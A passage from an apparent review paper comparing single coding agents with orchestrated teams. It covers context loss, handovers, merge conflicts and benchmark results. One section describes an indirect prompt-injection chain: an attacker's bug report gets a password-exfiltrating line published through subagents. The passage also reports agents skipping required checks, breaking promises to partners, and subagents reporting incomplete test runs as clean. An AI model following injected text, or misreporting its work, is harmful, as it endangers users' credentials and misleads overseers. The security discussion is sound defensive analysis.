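The inequality does not rule out gains from new evidence. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), which makes a similar argument about agents that debate each other, notes that information from outside the conversation can add to what the agents know. In coding, this information includes files and test results. But a single agent could usually open the same files and run the same tests, so new evidence gives a team an advantage only if the team can gather more of it than a single agent could.

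The best reply to the argument against splitting is that models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that a team may outperform a single agent once the single agent's use of its context has deteriorated enough. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument requires equal reasoning budgets.

Anchan and Sen turn the reply into a formula. In their simplest case, each agent handles one step and then hands over. Splitting pays once the number of steps *L* satisfies

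*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

Here *h* is the loss at each handover, *s* is the length of the summary in tokens, *k* is the number of tokens each step adds to the context, and *λ* is how fast the risk of failure grows with each token. If *λ* is zero, long contexts do no harm and splitting never helps. The paper's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, with 400 tokens per transaction, 300-token summaries and a loss of about 2% per handover. A single agent's failure rate reaches about 5% by the 22nd transaction, which is also where splitting starts to reduce failures. Splitting would help sooner if each agent handled four or five transactions, because there would be fewer handovers.

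They tested a version of this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. From separate measurements, they predicted that splitting the task would improve accuracy on ledgers of ten or more transactions. When a new agent took over every five transactions, the final balance was right in 64% of 20-transaction ledgers, against 49% with a single agent. At 100 transactions, the figures were 10% and 0%. However, they tested no ledgers of fewer than ten transactions, where they predicted a single agent would do better, and the margin of error for the loss caused by handovers includes zero. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that long contexts do harm than that handovers do.

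The gain doesn't strictly require a second agent. Claude Code and Codex also give up detail for a shorter context when they condense their own history. The practical question is which details are kept and who chooses them.

A reviewer given the writer's conversation also gets any reasoning that misled the writer. Han cites tests by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. For review, leaving out the writer's reasoning may be worth the lost context, as long as the reviewer still gets the code and test results.

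### Required steps that a model may skip

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, object to letting a model control the loop at all, because it samples its decisions about what to do next from a probability distribution, like the rest of its output. If the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report, a model in control may fetch one page twice, skip the fifth or write the report too early. A program that loops over the pages avoids these errors because it handles each page once and only then starts the report.

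A better model makes such slips less often but can't rule them out. If a model runs a required security check in 99% of tasks, its chance of running it in 100 tasks in a row is only 37%. Orchestration adds more decisions of this kind, such as whether to call the reviewer and whether to wait for its report.

Qi and colleagues propose putting the order of steps in ordinary code and calling the model only for the judgments within each step. This design is hard to apply to debugging, because the right next step depends on what the last one found. For example, a programmer can't list in advance the files an agent must read to fix a login bug, because the cause could be in the session check, the database or the test itself.

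They concede that fully exploratory tasks, such as looking for security flaws in a codebase, may suit a model-driven loop. For these tasks, they propose a loop in which code sets the step limit and the stopping checks while the model chooses each step. That keeps the agent from running forever, but the model can still look in the wrong place, because the code guarantees only what the programmer knew to require.

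In coding, that may be enough for the steps that matter most. Even before anyone has found the bug, it's clear that the tests should run after the last edit and that a risky change needs approval. A harness can enforce those two steps and let the model choose the others. It can't ensure that the tests are good or that the reviewer notices the bug.

As evidence, Qi and colleagues report that their agent scored 86.8% on three categories of OSWorld, a test of operating desktop software, with at most 15 steps. The best earlier system scored 80.4% with up to 100 steps. The tasks were not coding tasks. Qi and colleagues also didn't run the same agent with the model controlling the loop, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from moving control into code.

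### Authority that combines

The remaining argument comes from computer security. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. A program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because the program can't determine whose permission should apply.

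An orchestrated system can create the same situation, hostile text combined with the power to act on it, out of subagents that each look safe. Suppose one subagent reads public bug reports but has no credentials, while another can publish code but never reads anything directly from strangers. An attacker files a bug report that recommends adding a line that sends passwords to an outside server. The first subagent includes the recommended line in its report, the orchestrator copies it into a brief, and the second subagent publishes it.

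Indirect prompt injection means putting instructions in material that an agent will read. Wang and colleagues say it crosses the boundary between data, which informs a decision, and authority, which permits an effect. That boundary is hard to enforce in language models because both arrive as text. An agent that is safe on its own also may not be safe as part of a larger system. Wang and colleagues cite research on CaMeL, a defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Its guarantee for a single agent no longer holds when that agent calls another as a tool.

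The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under it, every program should run with only the permissions it needs for its job. Nowaczyk applies the principle to an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. Some of the agent's tools can only read data or run simulations, and those that adjust a vehicle's settings allow only small, reversible changes.

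This principle is also the best reply to the argument. A single agent that reads bug reports and holds the publishing credentials has everything an attacker needs in one context. Splitting the task at least makes it possible to keep the reports away from the credentials, but the separation has to cover messages as well as tools. If the subagent that reads the reports can return only a file name and a line number, it has little room to pass on an attacker's instruction or to explain the bug, so making the channel safer also means losing more information.

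Least privilege has limits here because an agent that publishes code needs permission to do so, and an attacker can misuse that permission. Hermes's rule that a subagent never gets a tool its parent lacks doesn't solve the problem either, because the hostile text reaches the parent in the subagent's report.

### What the arguments predict

The arguments predict the direction of the effects better than their size, which depends on the model, the task and the quality of the checks.

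| Argument | What to expect if it matters in practice | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Splitting hurts most in long chains of dependent steps without tests. Running tests helps more than adding reviewers that use the same model. | Each extra reviewer from the same model helps as much as the one before. |
| Information loss | At equal budgets, one agent does better on short tasks, and its lead shrinks as the material grows. Many team failures start with a fact missing from a brief or report. | Teams win on short tasks with the same budget, tools and evidence. |
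| Control by sampling | Agents that choose their own route sometimes skip required steps. Fixed routes help less when nobody knows the stages in advance. | Strong models skip steps so rarely that the missing guarantee hardly matters. |
| Combined authority | Attacks succeed even when the agent that reads hostile text has no credentials. Narrower permissions reduce the damage even when the text gets through. | Dividing the work stops attacks without any change to permissions or messages. |

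## Experiments comparing one agent with several

The most direct way to test these predictions is to give one agent and a team of agents the same tasks, model, tools and budget, and compare how much each gets done. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran such a test. The 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of the five topologies. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest of 2025.

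The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score. For example, the 81% gain in finance is a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
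| WorkBench | Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |

Judging by the traces, finance and planning seem to have come out so differently because finance tasks were easier to divide. For a question about a merger, one subagent can read the news while another searches the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In the planning tasks, a single agent crafts a wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate subagents, although the recipe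 lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

It's unclear whether the finance result counts against the information-loss argument. Teams won on fairly short tasks with the same tools, but the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of turns and the total reasoning tokens, with an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. But their settings allow a single agent 10 turns, while three subagents with three turns each in up to five rounds could take 45. They also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized teams. Because the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), this is inconsistent with equal token use. If the teams did have a larger budget, the finance gain is overstated and the losses elsewhere are understated.

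### The coding results

The first version of the study had no coding benchmarks. Kim and colleagues summarized it in a January 2026 blog post that covered 180 configurations and the first four benchmarks in the table. The later version added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench but used only 20 tasks from each, because every attempt needs its own isolated software environment and is expensive to run.

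The percentages are easier to interpret as counts because there are so few tasks. The results list nine models for each coding benchmark (eight according to the text), which makes 180 attempts per topology.

| Topology | SWE-bench Verified, solved of 180 | Terminal-Bench, solved of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 94 | 62 |
| Hybrid | 92 | 53 |
| Centralized | 91 | 50 |
| Decentralized | 89 | 58 |
| Independent | 80 | 63 |

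On Terminal-Bench, the 2% gain for independent agents amounts to one extra task, and the 19% loss for centralized teams amounts to twelve. Seven of those twelve come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved nine tasks alone and two with an orchestrator. The 95% confidence interval for any one model and topology is typically plus or minus 20 percentage points. The poor results for independent agents on SWE-bench are easier to believe, because that design has no step for choosing the best of three patches. On these tasks, the study gives no reason to expect an orchestrator to help and only weak evidence that it hurts.

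The averages also combine gains for some models with losses for others. The two weakest models on SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved a combined 4 of 40 tasks as single agents and 12 in centralized teams. The combined total for the other seven models fell from 90 of 140 tasks to 79.

Kim and colleagues call this pattern capability saturation. Once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks, they argue, adding agents improves results little or makes them worse, because fewer failures are left to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. The coding results fit the threshold well. In all nine cases where a single agent scored below 45%, the best of the four team designs beat it. In the nine cases at or above 45%, only one team beat the single agent, with GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The study was also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language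 models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

Some of that fit is probably due to chance. The best of four noisy scores will often beat a single noisy score, and three of the nine gains were of only one task. A model that does badly alone on 20 tasks through bad luck will also tend to do better on the next attempt, whatever the topology. Luck is a poor explanation for the gains of GPT-5 nano, which solved one task alone and between five and seven in each of the four team designs, but it could account for several of the smaller gains.

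The statistical support for capability saturation is also weaker than the paper suggests. The regression includes a term for the single agent's score, which remains significant after a correction for having data from only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.004). But this term is positive, which means that teams also do better on tasks that single agents find easy. Saturation corresponds to a different term, the single agent's score multiplied by a measure of team size, which is not significant after the correction (*p* = 0.105). A related term, which combines the score with error amplification, remains significant (*p* = 0.030). Capability saturation is plausible and has some support. If it holds, current models have little to gain from teams on SWE-bench-style bugs, where even a harness that can't delegate scores above 74%.

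### Error amplification

The study's most quoted numbers are error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. In the blog post, Kim and colleagues explained amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that teams without an orchestrator fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

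They can't. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. The 2026 paper separates two measures. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates,

*A*(task) = *E*(team) / *E*(single)

where *E* is the share of tasks failed. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. From their overall success rates, it works out at 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralized teams. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, which the researchers derived from the tokens in the traces. They are the same in both versions of the study, although the second added two benchmarks.

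The trace-level measure also does little to explain which teams succeed. Its own term in the regression is close to zero (*p* = 0.658). Each topology has a single value for all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the topologies.

Other figures in the study are better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Single agents left out a needed fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% when an orchestrator combined the reports. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, came to 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where subagents also message each other. The paper describes quality checks for such error counts only on the four non-coding benchmarks, so it's uncertain how far the improvement carries over to code.

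### Predicting which design will win

Kim and colleagues also tried to derive a rule for choosing a topology from their results. Their regression predicts a configuration's score from the strength of the model, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fit, it explains 37% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.373). The first version, with four benchmarks, reached an *R*² of 0.513.

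Model strength, tools and number of agents alone give 0.360, so all the coordination measures add about one percentage point. The researchers report that the rule nevertheless picks the best topology for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice.

The predictor did worse on newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but a centralized or decentralized team did best each time, beating a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with the two Gemini models. This test covered only web research, so it doesn't show how teams of newer models compare with single agents on code.

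In another web research experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the practice of pairing an expensive orchestrator with cheap subagents. They built centralized teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. Most mixed teams did much worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model, which suggests that saving money on subagents reduces performance. The differences between the two mixed arrangements are too small to show where a developer should put the better model.

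### What gets lost in a hand-off

Scores for whole systems rarely show why a team of agents failed. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) traced one cause of failure in a coding task. They asked models to build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks documents for policy breaches. In their own harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and delegates the programming to a subagent, which sees only the brief.

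The finished program must read uploaded files from a field named exactly "file_data". The orchestrator has this name in its standing instructions, and it is easy to check whether the name appears in the brief it gives the subagent. In 29 of 292 builds, about 10%, the orchestrator never passed the name on and the resulting code never read the field. One of Claude Opus 4.8's briefs mentioned a list of files but left out the field. The subagent's code tried three other names, so the program never read the contract it was meant to review. Among builds for that kind of document review, those with the fault scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

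Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the document review task, whose specification had no section on the interface. In a similar task whose specification repeated the field name, the name went missing in one of 42 builds. Losses also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 builds each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4, and the small open model GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8.

Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own harnesses, where the agent could read the interface from a file. None of them missed the field. This suggests a simple remedy: put exact details in a file that every subagent can open, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to copy them. That wouldn't help with everything. A field name is unusually easy to trace, while a lost customer preference or a half-remembered reason for a decision can't be traced in the same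 way. The 10% is therefore a minimum for this harness.

The benchmark doesn't show the overall loss from hand-offs. With instructions to test and improve its work, Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' harness, but Claude Code used about twice as many tokens. Without those instructions, token use was about equal and Opus 5 scored higher in the researchers' harness (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%).

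Reports can lose information, just as briefs can. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied this in web search, not coding, in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one condition, a single agent searched for everything. In another, an orchestrator had to send each item to a subagent with its own search tool. In a third, the orchestrator could choose between delegating and answering from memory. The items were independent, which should suit delegation, and the teams could run up to twice as many searches in total as the single agent.

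Forced delegation still did worse than the single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons and better in 10. For facts too recent to be in the models' training data, single agents averaged 75% and forced delegation 66%. The main exception was the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, which did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions. This fits the pattern that weaker models gain more from teams.

Much of the damage came from failures that the orchestrator never learned about. When a website refused access, a single agent could see the error and try another source, and it answered 73% of the affected items correctly. With delegation, accuracy on affected items was 52% to 54%, because the orchestrator received only the subagent's final answer. The affected items differed between conditions, so the gap may partly reflect harder questions. The same problem applies to code. In the login task, a subagent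 might be unable to run half the tests because a database is down and report only that it found no other failures.

Asking subagents for better reports didn't reliably fix this. In a test on questions about economic growth, Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report every page they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it reached alone. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%.

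Briefs also contained errors, often because the orchestrator added its own mistaken assumptions. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told a subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015. Checking the subagent's work would not have caught the mistake, because it was in the orchestrator's question.

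### Which models can delegate

Delegation may become safer as models improve, if stronger models lose fewer details. In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models on non-coding enterprise tasks. They work for Writer, which sells the harness they tested. On tasks that required subagents, Writer's model Palmyra X6 scored 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.85, Gemini 3.1 scored 0.70 and GLM 5.1 scored 0.58. Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 scored below 0.5.

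Strong models did best when delegating, which is compatible with capability saturation, Kim and colleagues' finding that strong models gain least from delegation. Sayed Ali and colleagues measured how well each model completes a task by delegating, not how much it gains over working alone. They had no single-agent condition for those tasks because their older harness couldn't delegate, so Sonnet 4.6 might have scored just as well alone. A strong model can be good at delegating and still have little need for it. A weak model has more to gain but handles the hand-offs badly, and which effect is larger may depend on how much information the brief has to include.

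Writer's harness also cut the average cost per task by 41% compared with the older one, with no clear change in quality. This result favours careful orchestration software, but the new harness also stored, shortened and reused context differently, and the study doesn't separate the effect of subagents from that of the other changes.

### A fixed route against a single prompt

In all the experiments so far, a model decided what to do next. Qi and colleagues argued that ordinary code should control the order of steps. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that idea by comparing two ways of running simulated customer-service conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, LangGraph, a widely used orchestration framework, followed a flowchart. It gave the model only the instructions for the current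 step, and at each fork it made an extra call to the model to choose a branch. In the second, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and chose each step itself.

The single prompt did better in all three settings, with 200 conversations per condition in each.

| Setting | Steps in the flowchart | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24% | 11.5% |
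| Technical support | 14 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17% | 5% |

With LangGraph, the model sometimes asked the same question repeatedly or ended a conversation too early. In the insurance conversations, a wrong branch at the start led to the wrong questions and then the wrong coverage decision, much as expected if early errors compound. Claude judged the conversations and might have favoured text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score them again. The single prompt still scored significantly higher on 11 of 15 measures, and LangGraph scored significantly higher on none.

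The title overstates this result. The single prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much because the model had to process the whole flowchart at every turn. A customer-service conversation also produces no test logs and doesn't require reading twenty files, so the single agent's context never became long and cluttered, which is the problem subagents are meant to prevent. LangGraph had no subagents here. It hid most of the procedure from one model, and a harness could enforce a required step without hiding the rest. The narrower lesson for coding is that showing the model one step at a time can do harm when the whole procedure fits comfortably in the context.

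### Very large builds

The case for orchestration is strongest in projects so large that one agent would need days. We can learn little about those from the trials by Kim and colleagues, which averaged 4,800 tokens. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system for large groups of agents and tests it on five tasks that each involve reproducing an existing piece of software. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, and every run had six hours. On average, one agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128.

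On one of the tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the experiment used up to 1,024 agents. The pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The experiment used real coding tasks, a recent model and a single-agent baseline. The single agent scored well below the 45% threshold, so a team would be expected to do better if capability saturation holds.

However, the runs had equal time, and 128 agents can use up to 128 times as many tokens in six hours as one agent. The extra tokens could explain much of the gain. Sayed Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the number of tokens accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance on its test of research agents. Equal time is the right comparison for a company that needs as much work as possible done by a deadline, even at a far higher cost. To test whether dividing the work makes better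 use of the same money, the experiment would also need a run that gives a single agent the same total tokens and as many days as it needs.

A large build without any single-agent run leaves even more questions open. It can show that a team of agents is able to produce a working compiler or browser, but not whether the team was necessary, whether the orchestrator's plan contributed anything beyond extra attempts, or how many similar projects failed before one succeeded. A good test suite may also explain much of the success, because any agent, including one working alone, can use it to find out what remains to be done.

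Such comparisons are hard to do well partly because long runs are expensive. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), which compares ways of organizing agents on long engineering and research tasks, puts the cost of a single long run at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Its experiments stop every method at the same total number of tokens, the control that the *Agensh* runs lack. But the researchers couldn't afford to repeat every combination of task and agent, and they ran each method three times on only one task, optimizing a small piece of performance-critical code.

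## Experiments with agents changing the same code in parallel

Suppose a program reads and writes prices directly in a database. One agent makes it faster by adding a cache, a store of recently read prices. It also changes the existing update function so that changing a price removes the old one from the cache. A second agent starts from the same original code and adds a function that updates many prices at once. Its function writes to the database, as the original code did. Each patch (set of changes) works alone, and the two combine without a warning. The combined program then goes wrong:

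1. It reads an item's price, 100, and stores it in the cache.
2. The bulk update changes the price in the database to 80 but leaves the cache alone.
3. The program reads the price again and gets 100 from the cache.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) uses this example to introduce STALE, a benchmark for integration failures, in which each agent's change works alone but the combined code does not. A reviewer who checked either patch alone would find nothing wrong. A test would catch the error only if it read a price, ran the bulk update and read the price again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, because one didn't know about the bulk update and the other didn't know about the cache.

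### Separate working copies and merging

The usual way to let several agents edit at once is to give each its own working copy, such as a Git worktree, and merge the results later. This keeps their edits apart but is not a security boundary. To merge two patches, Git compares both with the version they started from. If only one agent changed a passage, Git takes that agent's version. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a conflict for someone else to resolve.

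Git therefore detects only textual conflicts, in which edits overlap. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes these from build conflicts, in which the edits merge but the program no longer builds, and semantic conflicts, in which the program builds but behaves wrongly, as in the price example.

*Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system meant to catch incompatible plans earlier. Agents declare what they intend to change before they write, and ordinary software checks the declarations against each other. *AgentRoom* replaces separate copies with a shared workspace, where agents claim files and software merges their edits as they type. Claims are most useful when two agents want to edit the same function. In the price example, the first agent would also have to declare the new rule that every price update must clear the cache, and the second would have to see that the rule applied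 to its function.

### One agent or two for the same pair of changes

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) compared pairs of agents with single agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two compatible features to the same code. The researchers wrote a solution that implements both features together, but in 77% of tasks the separate solutions for the two features conflict. Two agents work in separate containers, one on each feature, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their patches and runs the tests for both features. If Git reports a conflict, the software first tries keeping both agents' lines, then tries a small model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

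The abstract reports an average loss of 30% from working in pairs, but the detailed counts show a loss of 46%. Across five models, single agents solved 1,039 tasks and pairs solved 558. GPT-5 solved 48% of tasks alone and 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47% alone and 26% in pairs.

Weak programming skills don't explain the loss. In a later version, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still fail about half the time on tasks where each agent can implement its own feature. They found that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so dividing such a task evidently doesn't have to lower the success rate this much.

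In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that could fail, and features failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, so the extra features would explain only part of the drop.

The agents in CooperBench know that they are teammates. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may not know about each other, because different developers sent them. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks. Each pairs a request from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, with a second request that the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two changes have to agree on an interface. They would not agree if, for example,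 one agent wrote a function that returns a list and the other agent's code expected a dictionary.

The other 85 tasks are labeled contradictory because their two requests need different changes to the same code, although one program can still satisfy both. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, both requests concern a function that checks variable names. One is to reject non-English letters and reserved words such as "True", and the other is to add an option to accept names with dots. With Claude Opus 4.8, a single agent given both requests solved this task, as did agents working in turn, but every parallel pair failed.

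Mediratta and colleagues tested seven combinations of harness and model. They ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and three open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters) in both Claude Code and Codex. Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The table shows how often its combined code satisfied both requests, and its token use relative to the single agent. Token use counts an output token as five input tokens and a token reread from the provider's cache as a tenth of an input token.

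| Arrangement (Opus 4.8) | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
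| Parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, set points and separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, messaging plus the peer's full request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The fall from 62% to 16% was from 31 successful tasks to 8, and the fall from 86% to 57% was from 30 to 20. Both are statistically significant. The open-weight models, which ran on all 155 tasks, showed the same pattern. Their average success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

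The clearest evidence that combining the patches was the problem comes from a condition in which agents could run the scoring tests for their own request. On contradictory tasks in this condition, each agent's patch passed the tests for its request 98% of the time, but the combination passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of the tasks.

### Taking turns, or using an orchestrator

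The remedy in the table that uses the fewest tokens is to let the second agent start from the first agent's finished code. With Opus 4.8, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% while using about the same number of tokens. The gain on complementary tasks, from 57% to 77%, could be chance (*p* = 0.065), but in the larger open-weight sample all six combinations improved significantly on both kinds of task. The main drawback is that the second agent has to wait. Mediratta and colleagues reject turn-taking as impractical for hundreds of developers who share a codebase. That objection is much weaker for one user's orchestrator with two editing subagents.

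Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost without a clear gain. The researchers had expected access to the history of earlier edits to help, but with it, the share of hand-offs in which an agent removed at least half the lines its predecessor had just added rose from 15% to 30%. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook those lines for a failed attempt at their own task. An orchestrator that runs editing subagents one after another should probably tell the second what the first one's change was for.

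The orchestrator condition comes closest to how Claude Code and Codex delegate work. The orchestrator saw both requests, had to give each to a subagent and could not edit anything itself. With Opus 4.8 it scored 58% and 77%, a little below the single agent, but differences this small are well within what chance could produce. The open-weight orchestrators did clearly worse than single agents, scoring 46% against 60% on contradictory tasks and 59% against 72% on complementary ones. An orchestrator could run its subagents in parallel or one after the other, so these scores don't show how much of its advantage over unaware agents came from seeing both requests and how much from avoiding parallel edits.

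The orchestrator's costs are harder to interpret, because Mediratta and colleagues don't say whether they counted the subagents' tokens. They almost certainly didn't for Codex, where the orchestrator's reported cost was 0.26 to 0.44 times that of a single agent, even though two unaware agents doing the same two jobs cost about as much as one. With Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the orchestrator cost more than two unaware agents, so the subagents' tokens may have been counted there, but other models in the same harness gave figures as low as 0.62. The 1.58 and 1.18 in the table are therefore best read as minimums.

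### Why agents that agreed still failed

Telling agents that a peer existed made no significant difference with Opus 4.8. Having them message each other at set points through separate inboxes doubled success on contradictory tasks to 32%, at more than twice the single agent's cost, but this was the best of four variants. With the open-weight models, messaging of any kind helped only a little, and separate inboxes had no clear advantage over a shared file.

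The Opus agents mostly discussed the right code. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks and 74% of those about complementary tasks. They did much worse at reading messages in time. Agents usually sent a message before editing, but they checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their turn. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read only about 22% of messages before making their first edit.

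Agents that agreed on a design in time could still fail because they hadn't settled who would write it. On contradictory tasks, 61% of runs with a concrete agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs passed. If both agents write the agreed version of a function, small differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order are enough to cause a conflict in Git. In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. Other pairs avoided the contested code altogether.

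When each agent also received the other's full request, the agents named an owner for the contested code in 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Agents may have agreed on an owner more easily when the task was easier, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the result supports having the orchestrator assign each shared function to one subagent in the brief. In 15% of conversations, the agents went further, with one implementing both requests and the other withdrawing.

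In CooperBench, letting agents message each other raised GPT-5's success rate after an ordinary Git merge from 14% to 20%. But after the benchmark's software also applied its two ways of resolving conflicts, the rate was 28% with or without messages. The messages had mainly prevented conflicts that the software could repair anyway. The paper also describes two agents that each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for templates. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed the default value of one of the new options, and their task failed.

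Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that acted as if their partner's clearly stated work didn't exist. They attributed another 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent that told its partner not to add a certain pattern because it would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the pattern. The merged code kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

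How much these failures matter in practice depends partly on whether anyone would notice them. On ParallACT's contradictory tasks, both patches passed their own tests in 58% of the parallel failures, and in 98% of those cases Git reported a conflict. A developer or a capable agent would see that warning and could rewrite the function. The benchmark allowed only automatic merging and a small merge model, so a real team would probably recover more than 16% of such tasks. The complementary failures are more worrying because in 53% of them the patches merged without a conflict but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. Only a test of the combined code would reveal the error.

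### What an accurate message can fix

STALE tests whether an agent can avoid such errors if it gets correct information before it starts. Xia and colleagues took 12 helper functions from Django, a framework for building websites. A script changed each one in three ways: it renamed the function, added a required input, or changed the type of the result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 worked from the old version and wrote new code that called the function. In one task, the script renamed a function that converts letters in phone numbers to digits, and the agent's code still called the old name. The patches merged cleanly, but the program stopped with an error.

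The combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. The design nearly guarantees this, since code that has to call a function by a name that no longer exists can hardly work. When the agent first received a message describing the change, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs, including all 36 in which the result type had changed. When the change was a new required input, the agent sometimes edited the helper function itself, which caused a textual conflict.

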